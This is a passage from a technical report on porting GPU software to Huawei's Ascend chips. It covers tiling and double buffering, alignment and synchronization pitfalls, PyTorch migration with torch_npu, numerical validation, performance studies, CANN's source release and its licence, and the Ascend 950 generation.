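        put c into z_queue, release a and b

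        # CopyOut
        c = next buffer in z_queue        # waits for the addition
        copy c into tile t of z, release c
```

The scalar unit sends out the loop's instructions without waiting for them to finish, so the transfer engine can start copying a second tile while the vector unit is still adding the first. This requires two buffers for each vector, one supplying the vector unit while the transfer engine fills the other, a technique called double buffering.

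| Time step | MTE2 copies in | Vector unit adds | MTE3 copies out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | tile 1 | – | – |
| 2 | tile 2 | tile 1 | – |
| 3 | tile 3 | tile 2 | tile 1 |
| 4 | tile 4 | tile 3 | tile 2 |

If the three stages take equally long and each vector has only one buffer, the vector unit works a third of the time, according to Huawei's *Enabling DoubleBuffer*. Processing 64 tiles on one core would then take 3 × 64 = 192 time steps. With double buffering it takes 66, because the last tile enters at step 64 and leaves two steps later. The real gain is likely to be smaller, since both transfer engines use the same main memory. Double buffering doesn't help when all the data fits into one tile.

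### How large a tile can be

The programmer also has to choose the tile size. The kernel keeps two buffers for each of three vectors, so six tiles must fit into the Unified Buffer at once. If the buffer holds C bytes and each number takes b bytes, a tile can contain at most

C / (2 × 3 × b) = C / (6b) numbers.

The *Triton Operator Development Guide* for Triton-Ascend, an Ascend version of the GPU kernel language Triton, gives the size of the Unified Buffer on the 910B generation as 192 KB, or 196,608 bytes. If each element of a tile takes up 12 bytes of the buffer, enough for six half-precision numbers, a tile can have at most 196,608 / 12 = 16,384 elements. A vector of 1,048,576 numbers then needs 64 tiles.

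The published figures do not make it entirely clear whether each vector core has 192 KB of Unified Buffer to itself. Xue and colleagues list 3.75 MB for the whole 910B, which is 192 KB per AI Core, or 96 KB for each of its two vector cores. However, the Triton-Ascend compiler allows a single program the full 192 KB, so this seems the better figure for the example.

The limit also changes between generations. On the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, Huawei's *GetUBSizeInBytes* returns a buffer size of 248 KB. The same formula then allows 21,152 numbers per tile, rounded down to a multiple of 16 for reasons explained below. The vector needs 50 tiles, the last only partly full. A kernel hard-coded for the old tile size would still fit but leave about a quarter of the buffer empty.

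### What goes wrong

**The tile is too large.** If a programmer doubles the tile to 32,768 numbers, the six buffers need 384 KB. The Triton-Ascend guide shows the compiler error for a similar case, in which the kernel needs 3,072,256 bits but only 1,572,864 (192 KB) are available. Programmers usually fix this by using smaller tiles and more loop passes, or by giving up double buffering. More complicated kernels reach the limit with smaller tiles because they also store intermediate results.

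A kernel can also have at most eight input buffers in its queues, according to Huawei's *Introduction to TQue*. With double buffering, which uses two buffers per input, that is enough for four separate inputs.

**The data is misaligned.** Ordinary copies to and from the Unified Buffer move data in units of 32 bytes, or 16 half-precision numbers. Suppose the vectors have 1,048,587 numbers, 11 more than before. The CUDA kernel needs one more block, and its `if` line stops the surplus threads. On Ascend, an ordinary copy of the last 11 numbers moves 16, as Huawei's *Non-Alignment Scenario* explains. Copying the result back to main memory then writes five invalid numbers after the end of z, possibly overwriting other data.

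Some chips support a copy instruction, DataCopyPad, that handles irregular lengths. It has many arguments, and Wen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *AscendCraft*, hid it from the AI models they used to write kernels because they considered it too verbose. On other chips the programmer needs a workaround. To write 19 numbers, for example, a kernel can write the first 16, then collect the last 16 in an aligned buffer and write those. This writes 13 numbers twice but changes nothing outside the result.

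The surplus numbers can also make a result wrong. They don't affect element-by-element addition, because the kernel can ignore the extra sums. But when the kernel computes the smallest number in a row, a surplus value may be smaller than all the real ones, so the programmer has to exclude these positions or fill them with a harmless value first.

Padding can waste memory and time even when the results are right. A half-precision matrix with three columns needs 6 bytes per row, but padding each row to 32 bytes makes it more than five times as large. The Triton-Ascend guide warns that such shapes can slow an operator considerably and recommends rearranging the data.

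**The stages are not synchronized.** The queues normally make each stage wait for the one before it. If the programmer bypasses them and controls the units directly, four things can go wrong in the addition kernel:

- The vector unit starts before the copy has finished and adds old or incomplete data.
- MTE3 starts before the addition has finished and copies out an incomplete result.
- MTE2 refills an input buffer too early and overwrites numbers that the vector unit still needs.
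- The vector unit starts the next tile too early and overwrites results that MTE3 has not yet copied out.

To prevent this, the programmer adds pairs of instructions. SetFlag signals that a step has finished, and WaitFlag holds back the next step until the signal arrives. The two must match exactly, and Huawei warns that a mismatch can disturb the current calculation or make the next operator time out. These errors can be hard to find because a missing flag may do no damage when a copy happens to finish early.

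CUDA programmers can make a similar mistake by leaving out a barrier, but the CUDA addition kernel needs none because it has no shared data. In Ascend C, even a simple addition needs buffers, tiles and synchronization. *AgenticCANN* notes that small mistakes in any of these can stop a kernel from compiling or make it access memory illegally.

### Why attention is much harder

Addition is easy to divide into tiles because no tile depends on another. Softmax, which turns a row of scores into weights that add up to one, is harder. If a row doesn't fit into one tile, the sample kernel by Wen and colleagues makes three passes over it and has to load the data again for each one. The first pass finds the largest score, the second adds up the exponentials of all scores relative to that maximum, and the third calculates the weights.

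Both of these operators use only the vector cores. Attention also needs the cube core, because it multiplies matrices before and after the softmax. A kernel that does all of this in one go, tile by tile, has to pass data back and forth on the 910B and 910C:

1. The cube core multiplies a tile of queries by a tile of keys, which gives the scores.
2. FixPipe writes the scores to main memory, and MTE2 copies them into the vector cores' Unified Buffers.
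3. The vector cores turn the scores into weights, and MTE3 writes these to main memory.
4. The cube core loads the weights and multiplies them by a tile of values.
5. The result goes back to the vector cores, which combine it with the results of earlier tiles.

On an Nvidia GPU, the matrix units and the general arithmetic units are in the same multiprocessor, so the scores can stay there throughout. On these Ascend chips, each tile crosses between the cores three times, and each crossing needs its own synchronization.

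Huawei provides a second pair of flags to coordinate work between cores. Setting a flag adds one to a counter. A waiting core continues only when the counter is above zero, and then subtracts one. There are 11 flag numbers, and a counter cannot exceed 15. Huawei's ready-made matrix multiplication functions use the same flags internally, so the company advises against combining these functions with hand-written flags. Programmers may therefore have to choose between using the ready-made functions and fully controlling the schedule.

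The cube and vector cores also have to work at the same time. Xue and colleagues give the 910B's peak as 294.9 trillion half-precision operations per second for the cube units and 9.2 trillion single-precision operations per second for the vector units, a ratio of 32 to 1. With a common attention size of 128 numbers per query, the cube units do about 512 operations per score, half before the softmax and half after it. In that time, the vector units can do only about 16 operations per score. Softmax needs several of these, including an exponential, and the vector units must also rescale the earlier results.

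This rough calculation suggests that the vector work can take about as long as the matrix multiplications, even though it involves far fewer operations. If the two kinds of core took turns, each would be idle about half the time. To avoid this, the programmer has the cube core start on the next tile of scores while the vector cores process the current one. Several tiles are then in progress at different stages, and each needs its own buffers and flags.

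Some combinations of matrix and vector work are easier. If a matrix multiplication is followed by ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, FixPipe can apply it while moving the result out of L0C, without using the vector cores. Huawei's documentation also has a short example in which data moves in only one direction, from a matrix multiplication to a vector core.

*CANN Bench* uses these differences to sort its 53 operators into four levels of difficulty. The 24 operators in the two lower levels use only the vector cores. The 21 in the third level combine matrix and vector work, but in simpler ways than the eight in the top level, which need both kinds of core to work closely together within one kernel. One of those eight is a form of attention that skips some tokens.

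### Uneven work in mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models cause a different problem, because the amount of work for each expert is known only when the model runs. If a model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts and 512 tokens arrive together, each expert receives 16 tokens on average, enough to fill one 16-row block for the cube unit. But some experts will receive more and others fewer. An expert with 17 tokens needs a second block in which 15 of the 16 rows are empty.

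Nvidia's matrix units also work on blocks of fixed size, so some of this waste occurs on both chips. But on Ascend, the programmer has to handle more of the uneven work explicitly. The kernel must calculate how many tiles each expert needs and divide them among a few dozen cores. Much of this logic runs on the slow scalar unit.

The tokens for one expert are also scattered across main memory. In a CUDA kernel, each thread can read from a different address. The Triton-Ascend guide instead recommends copying a larger contiguous block of data into the Unified Buffer and selecting the required values there. That works well if the block fits and the kernel needs much of it, but otherwise it copies a lot of unneeded data.

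### CUDA tuning choices that do not carry over

A CUDA kernel reflects many decisions that programmers made by testing it on Nvidia GPUs. Most of these decisions concern features that the Ascend 910 generation lacks or handles differently.

| Decision | Nvidia GPU | Ascend 910B and 910C |
|---|---|---|
| How to divide the work | Many blocks, which the GPU distributes | About one task per core, with a loop over tiles |
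| How to hide memory delays | Enough warps to switch between | Two buffers and overlapping stages |
| How large to make a tile | Depends on registers and shared memory | Depends on the Unified Buffer or the L0 buffers |
| How to arrange data | Neighbouring threads read neighbouring addresses | 32-byte units for vectors, special block layouts for the cube unit |
| How to synchronize | Barriers between threads in a block | Queues and flags between units and cores |

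The CUDA addition kernel starts 4,096 blocks, which is normal for a GPU. Ascend's software accepts up to 65,535 tasks at once, but the 910B has only 40 vector cores, so most tasks have to wait for a later round, and each round adds start-up time. With 4,096 small tasks, the kernel would still give the right answer, but it would probably be slow. The Triton-Ascend guide therefore recommends starting one task per core and having each task loop over its share of the data.

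Choosing the tile size also takes care. The guide generally advises making tiles as large as possible, but smaller tiles can be faster when large ones leave each core with only one or two. If 40 cores share the 64 tiles of the addition example, 24 cores get two tiles and 16 get one, so the three stages hardly overlap. If each stage takes one time step per tile, the work takes four steps. With 256 tiles, each a quarter of that size, no core gets more than seven. Each stage then takes a quarter of a step per tile, and the work finishes in (7 + 2) / 4 = 2.25 steps. This estimate leaves out the fixed time needed to start each transfer, which makes very small tiles slower again.

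Vectors that do not divide evenly need still more code. In Huawei's *DoubleBuffer Scenario*, the addition kernel uses different settings for cores with more data and cores with less, and processes the last tile on each core separately.

Matrix kernels also need a suitable data layout. Huawei recommends a different storage order for each of the cube unit's three buffers, and the transfer engines convert the data as they move it. In L0A and L0B, data must be aligned to 512 bytes, the size of one 16 by 16 half-precision block. A CUDA kernel's layout is designed around its threads, so the programmer usually has to redesign it. Triton-Ascend's *GPU Triton算子迁移* includes a migration checklist that lists getting correct results before adjusting the code for speed.

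The difference between the two platforms is smaller for the fastest CUDA kernels. Recent Nvidia GPUs also have a dedicated engine for moving tiles, and in their best attention kernels the programmer explicitly overlaps the softmax with matrix multiplication. Engineers who write such kernels will find much of Ascend C familiar. But Ascend C requires some of these techniques from the start, while a CUDA programmer can begin with a simple working kernel and add them where speed matters.

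Newer Ascend chips also reduce this difference. Huawei's *NPU Architecture Version 351x* describes vector cores with four warp schedulers each, which allow SIMT code similar to CUDA's. But the pipeline is still explicit. In a tutorial on programming the Atlas 950, Huawei (2026) told developers that all transfers run independently and need set and wait flags. Shared kernel languages such as TileLang and AI models that write kernels can do part of this work, but the finished program must still follow the same rules.

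## Moving a PyTorch program with Huawei's adapter

A PyTorch program that uses only operators for which Huawei already supplies kernels may need only a few changed lines to run with the torch_npu adapter. Checking that its results are correct and making it fast usually take longer.

### How PyTorch finds a kernel

PyTorch in effect keeps a large table with a row for each operator and a column for each type of device. Every tensor (an array of numbers, such as a matrix) carries labels called dispatch keys, which PyTorch uses to choose the column where it looks for a kernel.

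A tensor usually has several keys. In an example from PyTorch's *Operator Registration*, a tensor on an Nvidia GPU has the keys `CUDA` and `AutogradCUDA`, among others. PyTorch handles `AutogradCUDA` first, recording the operation so that it can later calculate how to change the model's parameters. It then calls the CUDA kernel.

PyTorch supports a limited number of keys, so makers of newer chips share a reserved one called PrivateUse1, as PyTorch's *Facilitating New Backend Integration by PrivateUse1* (2023) explains. torch_npu registers Ascend kernels under this key and renames it `npu`. A developer can then write `device="npu:0"` to place a tensor on the first Ascend chip. The registered functions have the same interface as PyTorch's own but call CANN operators, according to Huawei's *单算子适配OpPlugin插件开发*.

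PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants. A chip maker has to supply only about a dozen at first, mainly for allocating memory and copying data. PyTorch can run the others on the CPU, copying the inputs there and the result back.

This CPU fallback keeps a program working but can be very slow. Suppose an operator reads 100 MB and writes 100 MB. At 1.6 TB per second, the memory bandwidth of one 910C die, this takes about 0.125 milliseconds. Assuming the connection to the CPU carries 25 GB per second, the copying alone takes 8 milliseconds, 64 times as long.

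### The migration step by step

MindStudio's *msTT Quick Start in PyTorch Scenarios*, a guide to Huawei's development tools, demonstrates the procedure with ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Together with Huawei's other guides, it gives the following steps:

1. Install matching versions of the driver, firmware, CANN, PyTorch and torch_npu. For example, Ascend's *TorchNPU* pairs version 2.12.0 of the adapter with PyTorch 2.12.0 and CANN 9.1.0.
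2. Change the device names from CUDA to NPU, either by hand or with Huawei's automatic transfer tool.
3. If the program uses several chips, replace Nvidia's communication library NCCL with Huawei's HCCL.
4. Run the program and check that it trains and saves its parameters.
5. List the operators and library functions that Ascend doesn't support, using Huawei's analysis tool.
6. Compare the numerical results with those from the GPU.
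7. Profile the program, which means measuring how long each part takes.
8. Tune the slow parts.

The analysis tool in step 5 needs only a CPU, so a company can also use it before buying any Ascend chips. The code for steps 2 and 3 might look like this:

```
# Before, on Nvidia
import torch
import torch.distributed as dist

dist.init_process_group("nccl")
model = MyModel().cuda()
x = torch.randn(32, 128, device="cuda")

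# After, changed by hand
import torch
import torch_npu
import torch.distributed as dist

dist.init_process_group("hccl")
model = MyModel().npu()
x = torch.randn(32, 128, device="npu")

# After, with the automatic transfer tool
import torch
import torch_npu
from torch_npu.contrib import transfer_to_npu
# ... the rest stays as it was on Nvidia
```

The transfer tool redirects CUDA calls to Ascend while the program runs. It also switches NCCL to HCCL when the program sets up communication, but it can't find every place where the code assumes NCCL. If a later line contains `if backend == 'nccl'`, the developer has to change the name by hand, according to Huawei's *Automatic Migration*. The tool also disables `torch.jit.script`, a PyTorch compiler that doesn't support the Python features the tool relies on. For programs that need this compiler, Huawei offers a second tool, GPU2Ascend, which rewrites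 the source files and reports its changes.

Huawei lists four PyTorch releases that the transfer tool supports, the newest being 2.8.0, but the example in MindStudio's documentation uses 2.9.0. torch_npu had reached 2.14.0 by November 2026. A developer with a recent version may have to test whether the tool works.

Huawei counts a migration as successful once the program prints its progress and saves its parameters. MindStudio's example uses dummy data, so its success shows only that the program runs, not that a model would learn correctly. The first training step in the example took 4.9 seconds and later ones about 0.06 seconds, so speed measurements should exclude the first step.

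Tuning often means replacing several small operators with one fused kernel, which avoids repeatedly reading from and writing to main memory. For instance, MindStudio recommends replacing PyTorch's AdamW optimizer, which updates a model's parameters during training, with Huawei's `NpuFusedAdamW`. The change is small, but the program then needs separate code for Nvidia and Ascend.

### Which parts of a program cause work

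| Part of the program | What happens on Ascend | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard operators | torch_npu calls an existing kernel | None, apart from tuning |
| Missing operators | An error or slow CPU fallback | Combine other operators or write a kernel |
| Custom CUDA extensions | The CUDA code cannot run | Write a new kernel in Ascend C and register it with PyTorch |
| Nvidia-only libraries | An error when the program loads or calls them | Install an Ascend version, if there is one, or remove the calls |
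| Unsupported number formats | An error or a silent loss of precision | Change the format or calculate on the CPU |
| Dynamic shapes | New data sizes may require compilation or run slowly | Use precompiled kernels or pad data to fixed sizes |

Custom extensions usually take the most work because someone has to rewrite their kernels. Huawei's *Adaptation Description* explains that PyTorch's mechanism for adding operators also works with Ascend, so the surrounding Python code can stay mostly the same.

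Libraries can cause problems even when the model is ordinary. Neither of Huawei's migration tools can convert FusedAdam, an optimizer from Nvidia's APEX library, so developers have to replace it themselves. Some programs stop with only the message "Segmentation fault", which Huawei traces to logging libraries that use TensorBoard or to code that compares single numbers stored on different devices.

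Dynamic shapes are common in language models because sentences differ in length. If a kernel suits only one length, the software may have to prepare another kernel for each new length. Huawei's analysis tool can report where shapes change, but the developer has to add a line to the training loop and run the program.

*Mind the Gap* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found hardware-accelerated versions of 488 operators on an Nvidia H200 and 407 on an Ascend 910B, about 17% fewer. The missing operators included some for sparse matrices, compressed 4-bit weights, attention and training. Only 34 operators raised an error as unimplemented in the tests, but the tests didn't cover every operator, and some operators fell back to the CPU without warning.

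The count overstates a few of these gaps. For example, PyTorch's fused Adam operator was missing, but Huawei offers fused optimizers under its own names. The program must call them explicitly, so unchanged code doesn't benefit.

Most Ascend operators in the study also couldn't process 64-bit floating-point numbers. Some stopped with an error, while others silently converted the data to a less precise format, which is more dangerous because the program appears to work.

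### Telling rounding from a fault

Two correct kernels can give different sums because computers round after each addition, and the kernels may add the numbers in a different order. In half precision, which uses 16 bits per number, the values between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so 2,049 does not exist. Suppose two kernels add 2,048, 1 and 1 in this format:

- Kernel A starts with 2,048 + 1 and rounds the result to 2,048. It adds the second 1 and again gets 2,048.
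- Kernel B starts with 1 + 1 = 2, then adds 2,048 and gets 2,050.

Only B's answer is exact, but neither kernel is faulty. Such differences are normal because GPU and Ascend kernels divide long sums into different tiles. Many kernels keep the differences small by adding in single precision (32 bits). *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes, such as different approximations of the exponential function.

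Developers therefore accept two results a and b as equal if

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol × |b|

Here atol is a fixed allowance, and rtol sets an allowance that grows with the size of the result. Wen, Ma and colleagues set atol to 0.0005 and rtol to 0.0001. For b = 2,050, these values allow a difference of about 0.2, so the harmless difference of 2 in the example would count as a fault. Such tight limits make more sense for single precision.

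The limit should also depend on how many numbers a kernel adds. For half precision, Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 0.004 for fewer than 2,000 additions and 0.1 for 10,000. If 0.004 is a relative tolerance, it allows a difference of 8.2 in the example, so both kernels pass.

A loose tolerance can hide faults, though. Suppose kernel C has a bug and returns only the first number. With these inputs it returns 2,048, the same as kernel A, so no tolerance can expose the bug. If the inputs are 1, 1 and 1, A and B return 3 but C returns 1, which is why testers need varied inputs. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) warns that a tolerance suited to the hardest inputs can miss faults on others.

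The pattern of errors can also help identify rounding as their cause. *AscSpMM* (2026) compared an Ascend kernel for multiplying sparse matrices with a CPU version. The largest relative errors were about 0.2% in either direction, while the average was less than one in a million. Errors grew with the number of additions and showed no lasting bias up or down, as expected from rounding.

A GPU result isn't necessarily correct, so Liu, Wang and colleagues use a higher-precision CPU calculation as the reference. They also limit extreme inputs. In one test, an operator divided by a tiny number, which magnified an acceptable rounding error until the test failed.

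To compare a whole model on the two chips, MindStudio first checks that both runs use the same library versions, settings, data, starting parameters and random numbers. Its msProbe tool then records the inputs and outputs of PyTorch functions on each chip and lists suspicious differences.

Liu, Wang and colleagues at China Telecom and Huawei start with a very small model on one chip and enlarge it until the results diverge. If the first loss (the measure of the model's error) differs, the problem is probably in the forward calculation. If the loss differs only after the first parameter update, they check the gradients or the optimizer.

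They used this method before a training run on thousands of chips. The first loss matched on both types of hardware, but the backward calculation did not, because one framework applied weight decay, which shrinks parameters slightly during training, differently. Testing individual kernels might have missed this, because each kernel could have been correct.

Some of the kernels themselves are faulty. Wen, Ma and colleagues ran 87,840 models on five types of hardware, and 5.1% gave different results on Ascend than on Nvidia, compared with 0.2% on AMD. They found 13 faulty Ascend operators, most of them used in the backward calculations for training. One returned 8-bit integers where the program expected another format.

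These models were random combinations of parts from about 4,000 real ones, so 5.1% isn't the share of ordinary programs that would fail. Real programs use common operators more often, and Huawei has released newer software since. But AMD's much lower figure on the same test suggests that rounding alone doesn't explain Ascend's result.

### How fast the first versions run

A program that passes these checks may still be slow. *TrainBridge* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) moved five PyTorch training programs from Nvidia H100s to the same number of Ascend 910Cs. For four of the programs, the first working version took an average of 2.8 times as long as on the H100s. The 910C has roughly 76% of the H100's peak speed for the relevant formats, which would explain a slowdown of only about 1.3 times.

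The fifth program, a small language model, helps explain the rest. Volunteers compete to train it as quickly as possible on eight H100s. One version gave these times:

| Version | Training time |
|---|---|
| H100, with PyTorch's compiler | 128 seconds |
| H100, without the compiler | 338 seconds |
| 910C, first port | 563 seconds |

The H100 was 4.4 times as fast as the 910C when it used PyTorch's compiler, but only 1.7 times as fast without it. Much of the gap therefore comes from missing compilation on Ascend, rather than slow chips or slow individual kernels. Huawei advertises support for the compiler, but Chen and colleagues could not get a complete compiled version of this program to run on Ascend.

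They instead had an AI agent study what the compiler had changed on the GPU and make similar changes directly to the Ascend program. Rewriting one operation, which shifted part of the attention data by one token, cut its time from 2.6 to 0.5 milliseconds. The language model's gap fell from 4.0 to 2.0 over 27 versions. Tuning the other four programs for up to eight hours each cut their average gap from 2.8 to 1.5.

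Differences of this size can determine whether porting saves money. In the earlier hypothetical example, the company would never break even if it needed 2.5 Ascend chips to replace each Nvidia chip, but if it needed only 1.5, it would break even after replacing about 333 Nvidia chips.

Programs that people had tuned longer for Nvidia generally slowed down more when moved to Ascend. An early version of the language model took twice as long on Ascend before tuning, while most later versions took more than four times as long. Chen and colleagues used no more than eight chips and don't give the working hours for the first ports, so their results are little help in estimating the full cost for a large company.

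### Scientific computing on Ascend

Scientific programs are often harder to move because many need 64-bit numbers, while Ascend is fastest with 16-bit ones. Xue and colleagues ported five scientific applications using Bisheng C++, a lower-level programming interface, instead of torch_npu. In several cases they changed the algorithm as well as the code.

HPL-MxP, a benchmark for supercomputers, solves a large system of equations, Ax = b. The Ascend chips split A into two simpler matrices, the step that takes the most computation, using 16-bit inputs and 32-bit sums. This gives an approximate solution x. The CPU then calculates the remaining error, r = b − Ax, in 64-bit precision. In the simplest form of this method, the program solves Ad = r for a correction d, adds it to x and repeats until the error is small enough.

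For N equations, splitting the matrix takes on the order of N³ operations, but each correction takes only about N². The fast chips can therefore do most of the computation without making the final answer less accurate.

The researchers also ported a method for singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into simpler components. CANN had no ready-made kernel for it. They ran the matrix multiplications on Ascend and a step with many branches on the CPU. In single precision, rounding errors kept another step from making vectors fully perpendicular to one another, so the program had to repeat it two or three times.

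The oldest chip in the study, the 910A, has no 32-bit matrix units. *SGEMM-cube* (2025) describes how to approximate 32-bit multiplication with 16-bit units. A program can split each number into a large and a small 16-bit part and combine three products, ignoring the product of the two small parts. This cuts the chip's theoretical speed from 256 to about 85 trillion operations per second.

Such methods help only when most of the work is matrix multiplication. Xue and colleagues measured 0.7 to 1.5 trillion operations per second when multiplying a matrix by a single vector, less than 1% of the half-precision speed for multiplying two large matrices. Multiplying by a vector uses each matrix entry only once, so the chip mostly waits for data from memory. An adapter can call the right kernel for such a program but cannot remove this limit.

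### MindSpore

MindSpore, Huawei's framework, does the same job as PyTorch but supports Ascend without a separate adapter. *AcOrch* (2026) cites benchmarks in which MindSpore ran faster than PyTorch on Ascend. Liu, Wang and colleagues used MindSpore to train the TeleChat3 models, which have from 105 billion to more than a trillion parameters.

For developers with existing PyTorch code, however, moving to MindSpore means changing the framework and the chip at once. They have to rewrite the model and training code, replace PyTorch libraries and check for differences between the frameworks, such as in weight decay. With torch_npu, they can keep most of their program and compare the ported version with the original on a GPU.

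PyTorch also gives teams more choice of hardware later. Wen, Ma and colleagues chose it for their tests because it was the only framework that all five hardware makers actively supported. A team starting a new project solely for Ascend may still prefer MindSpore, but one that hopes to keep using Nvidia chips, or might buy from another Chinese maker, has good reason to stay with PyTorch.

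## How Huawei changed CANN and the Ascend chip to ease porting

Until late 2025, a developer who found a fault in one of Huawei's kernels usually could not read its source code. Writing a replacement meant learning a programming style very unlike CUDA's. Huawei has since published most of CANN's source code and added a second, CUDA-like way to program the Ascend 950 generation.

### Opening CANN's source code

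Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open CANN. In a speech the following month, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) traced the decision to DeepSeek. After DeepSeek released its models openly, customers raised many problems with Ascend and suggested improvements. Xu said Huawei would earn its AI revenue from hardware, which removed the main commercial reason for keeping the software closed. Design & Reuse quotes Xu as saying that opening CANN would help "speed up innovation from developers" and make Ascend easier to use.

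Huawei promised to open only the interfaces of the compiler and the virtual instruction set (an intermediate machine language that hides differences between chips). It would publish the source code for the rest of CANN for the 910B and 910C by 31 December 2025, and open later versions when the matching chips came out.

Huawei's announcements give this sequence:

- September 2025, planned: all of CANN's operators, on the Chinese code-hosting site GitCode, according to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025).
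- December 2025, planned: the Graph Engine, Ascend C, specialized libraries and MindIE, Huawei's software for serving models.
- February 2026: GMT8 Press' *The ascend CANN completes open source and open access* (2026) reported that the work was complete.
- May 2026: Huawei counted more than 50 open code repositories and 800 operators, according to Zhang (2026), in *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座*.
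- August 2026: Huawei had released AscendNPU IR, the foundation of its BiSheng compiler, as Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026) reported.

AscendNPU IR is the form a program takes inside the compiler, between source code and machine instructions. Its release went further than the 2025 promise, because programming language designers can now build on it directly. But they would probably still need Huawei to fix any fault in the final step, which turns this form into machine instructions.

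CANN is also open source in a narrower sense than usual. Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* lets anyone use, change and pass on the code free of charge, but only for systems with Huawei's AI chips, whereas open-source licences normally allow any use on any hardware. A developer may not, for example, adapt a CANN kernel for a Cambricon chip.

Huawei can end the licence if users break its terms or sue anyone over a claim that CANN infringes their intellectual property. Users must then delete the software. These limits may not matter to a company that ports only to Ascend, but they are a drawback for one that wants to spread the cost of porting over several Chinese chips.

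Some of Huawei's tools have freer terms. MindStudio's *LICENSE Statement* puts the product's code under the Mulan Permissive Software License. *Mulan Permissive Software License v2* (Open Source Initiative, 2020) grants a permanent, irrevocable copyright licence and does not restrict use to one company's chips.

### What a developer can do with the source

Suppose a model needs an operator that multiplies x by the sigmoid of y, element by element, and CANN has no fused kernel for it. A developer can start from the published kernel for ordinary multiplication. The CopyIn and CopyOut stages, the queues and the division into tiles can stay as they are. The developer only has to write new lines in the Compute stage and add a buffer for the intermediate result.

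That buffer makes the largest possible tile smaller, because seven tiles must now fit into the Unified Buffer instead of six. On the 910B, a tile of half-precision numbers can have at most 196,608 / (7 × 2) = 14,043 elements, or 14,032 after rounding down to a multiple of 16. The developer has to notice this, but does not have to design the whole pipeline.

Source code is even more useful when an operator exists but is wrong. In tests by Wen, Ma and colleagues, for example, one operator wrongly returned 8-bit integers. A developer who has the source can look for where the kernel sets the output format, correct it, and use the repaired version the same day, rather than only being able to report the error and work around it.

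Other users benefit only if the repair is merged into CANN. Under CANN's *Contributions*, outsiders sign a contributor agreement and submit the change for automated checks and code review. According to Zhang, Huawei has also separated the operators and the communication library so that each can be updated independently. This should let users install a fix without replacing all of CANN.

The source code helps less with writing a new attention kernel. The developer can read how Huawei's engineers schedule the cube and vector cores, but still has to understand that schedule well enough to change it.

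Huawei promised hardware as well as code. Zhang Dixuan, who heads its Ascend business, committed 1,500 PFLOPS of computing power (one PFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second) and 30,000 development boards a year to the open-source effort. Xu said a system of 384 910C chips delivers up to 300 PFLOPS. If both figures use the same number format, the yearly computing commitment equals five such systems, or 1,920 chips. In May 2026 Huawei added a fund with the computing power of 10,000 cards for work on operators and libraries. Both pledges are in hardware, so they are hard to compare with a software budget.

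### Threads, number formats and memory on the Ascend 950

The Ascend 950 keeps the older vector style, which Huawei calls SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), and adds SIMT, the thread-based style that CUDA uses. Xu recommended SIMT for fragmented data.

An example is collecting the scattered tokens for one expert in a mixture-of-experts model. In the thread style, the kernel is short:

```
gather(x, index, out, n):         # each thread runs this once
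    i = block_number * 256 + thread_number
    if i < n:
        out[i] = x[index[i]]
```

On the 950, this kernel can keep roughly the form it has in CUDA, without the block copies that the 910 generation needs.

The chip also fetches data from memory in smaller pieces, 128 bytes at a time instead of 512. Suppose a recommendation system looks up 10,000 scattered entries of 128 bytes each. The older chip moves 5.12 MB to get 1.28 MB of useful data. The 950 moves only the 1.28 MB, provided the entries line up with the pieces. The gain is much smaller for a large language model, where the data for one token may take up several thousand contiguous bytes.

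New number formats remove another porting step. The 950 can calculate directly with the 8-bit formats FP8 and MXFP8 and the 4-bit format MXFP4, so developers no longer have to convert an FP8 model to another format before running it. In the MX formats, small groups of numbers share a scaling factor, which helps preserve accuracy. FP8 also takes half the memory of a 16-bit format. The 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek's V3 take about 671 GB in FP8 and 1,342 GB in 16 bits. With 128 GB per chip, the parameters alone need at least six chips in FP8 and 11 in 16 bits.

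Huawei added its own number format, HiF8, which varies how many bits it uses for a number's range and how many for its precision. Huawei says its precision is close to that of 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's chips do not support HiF8, so adopting it makes a program fit Ascend better but harder to move back to Nvidia. Models in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, need conversion to run on the Ascend 950, because the only 4-bit format Huawei lists for that chip is MXFP4.

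How much of a CUDA program carries over therefore depends on what it does:

| In the CUDA program | On the Ascend 950 |
|---|---|
| Code for one thread, with a thread number | Carries over to SIMT code on the vector cores |
| Thread blocks and warps | Similar concepts, but the best sizes differ |
| Reads from scattered addresses | Much easier than on the 910 generation |
| FP8 and MXFP4 data | The chip supports both |
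| Matrix multiplication on Tensor Cores | Needs new code for the cube unit and its buffers |
| Overlap of copying and calculation | Needs Ascend's own queues or flags |
| Calls to cuDNN and other Nvidia libraries | Need CANN equivalents |
| A compiled CUDA program | Does not run |

The upper rows cover many small custom kernels, which are often the reason an otherwise ordinary PyTorch program won't run. The fastest attention kernels depend mostly on the features in the matrix and overlap rows, and porting them to the 950 still requires much of the restructuring that the 910 generation required.

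### The 950PR and the 950DT

Huawei makes two versions of the chip from the same die, with different memory to suit the two stages of inference. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's parameters for each token, so memory speed matters most.

| | 950PR | 950DT |
|---|---|---|
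| Intended use | Prefill and recommendation systems | Decode and training |
| Memory | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB per second | 4 TB per second |
| Peak speed in FP8 | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS |
| Bandwidth between chips | 2 TB per second | 2 TB per second |

The memory figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025). Reading 100 GB of parameters for every new token would take 62.5 milliseconds on the 950PR and 25 on the 950DT, limiting a single conversation to 16 tokens per second on the first chip and 40 on the second. In practice, a chip serves many conversations at once and uses each parameter it reads for all of them.

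The 950PR and 950DT share a die, so a kernel written for one should run on the other. But it may need different tuning, because a kernel limited by memory on the 950PR may be limited by arithmetic on the 950DT.

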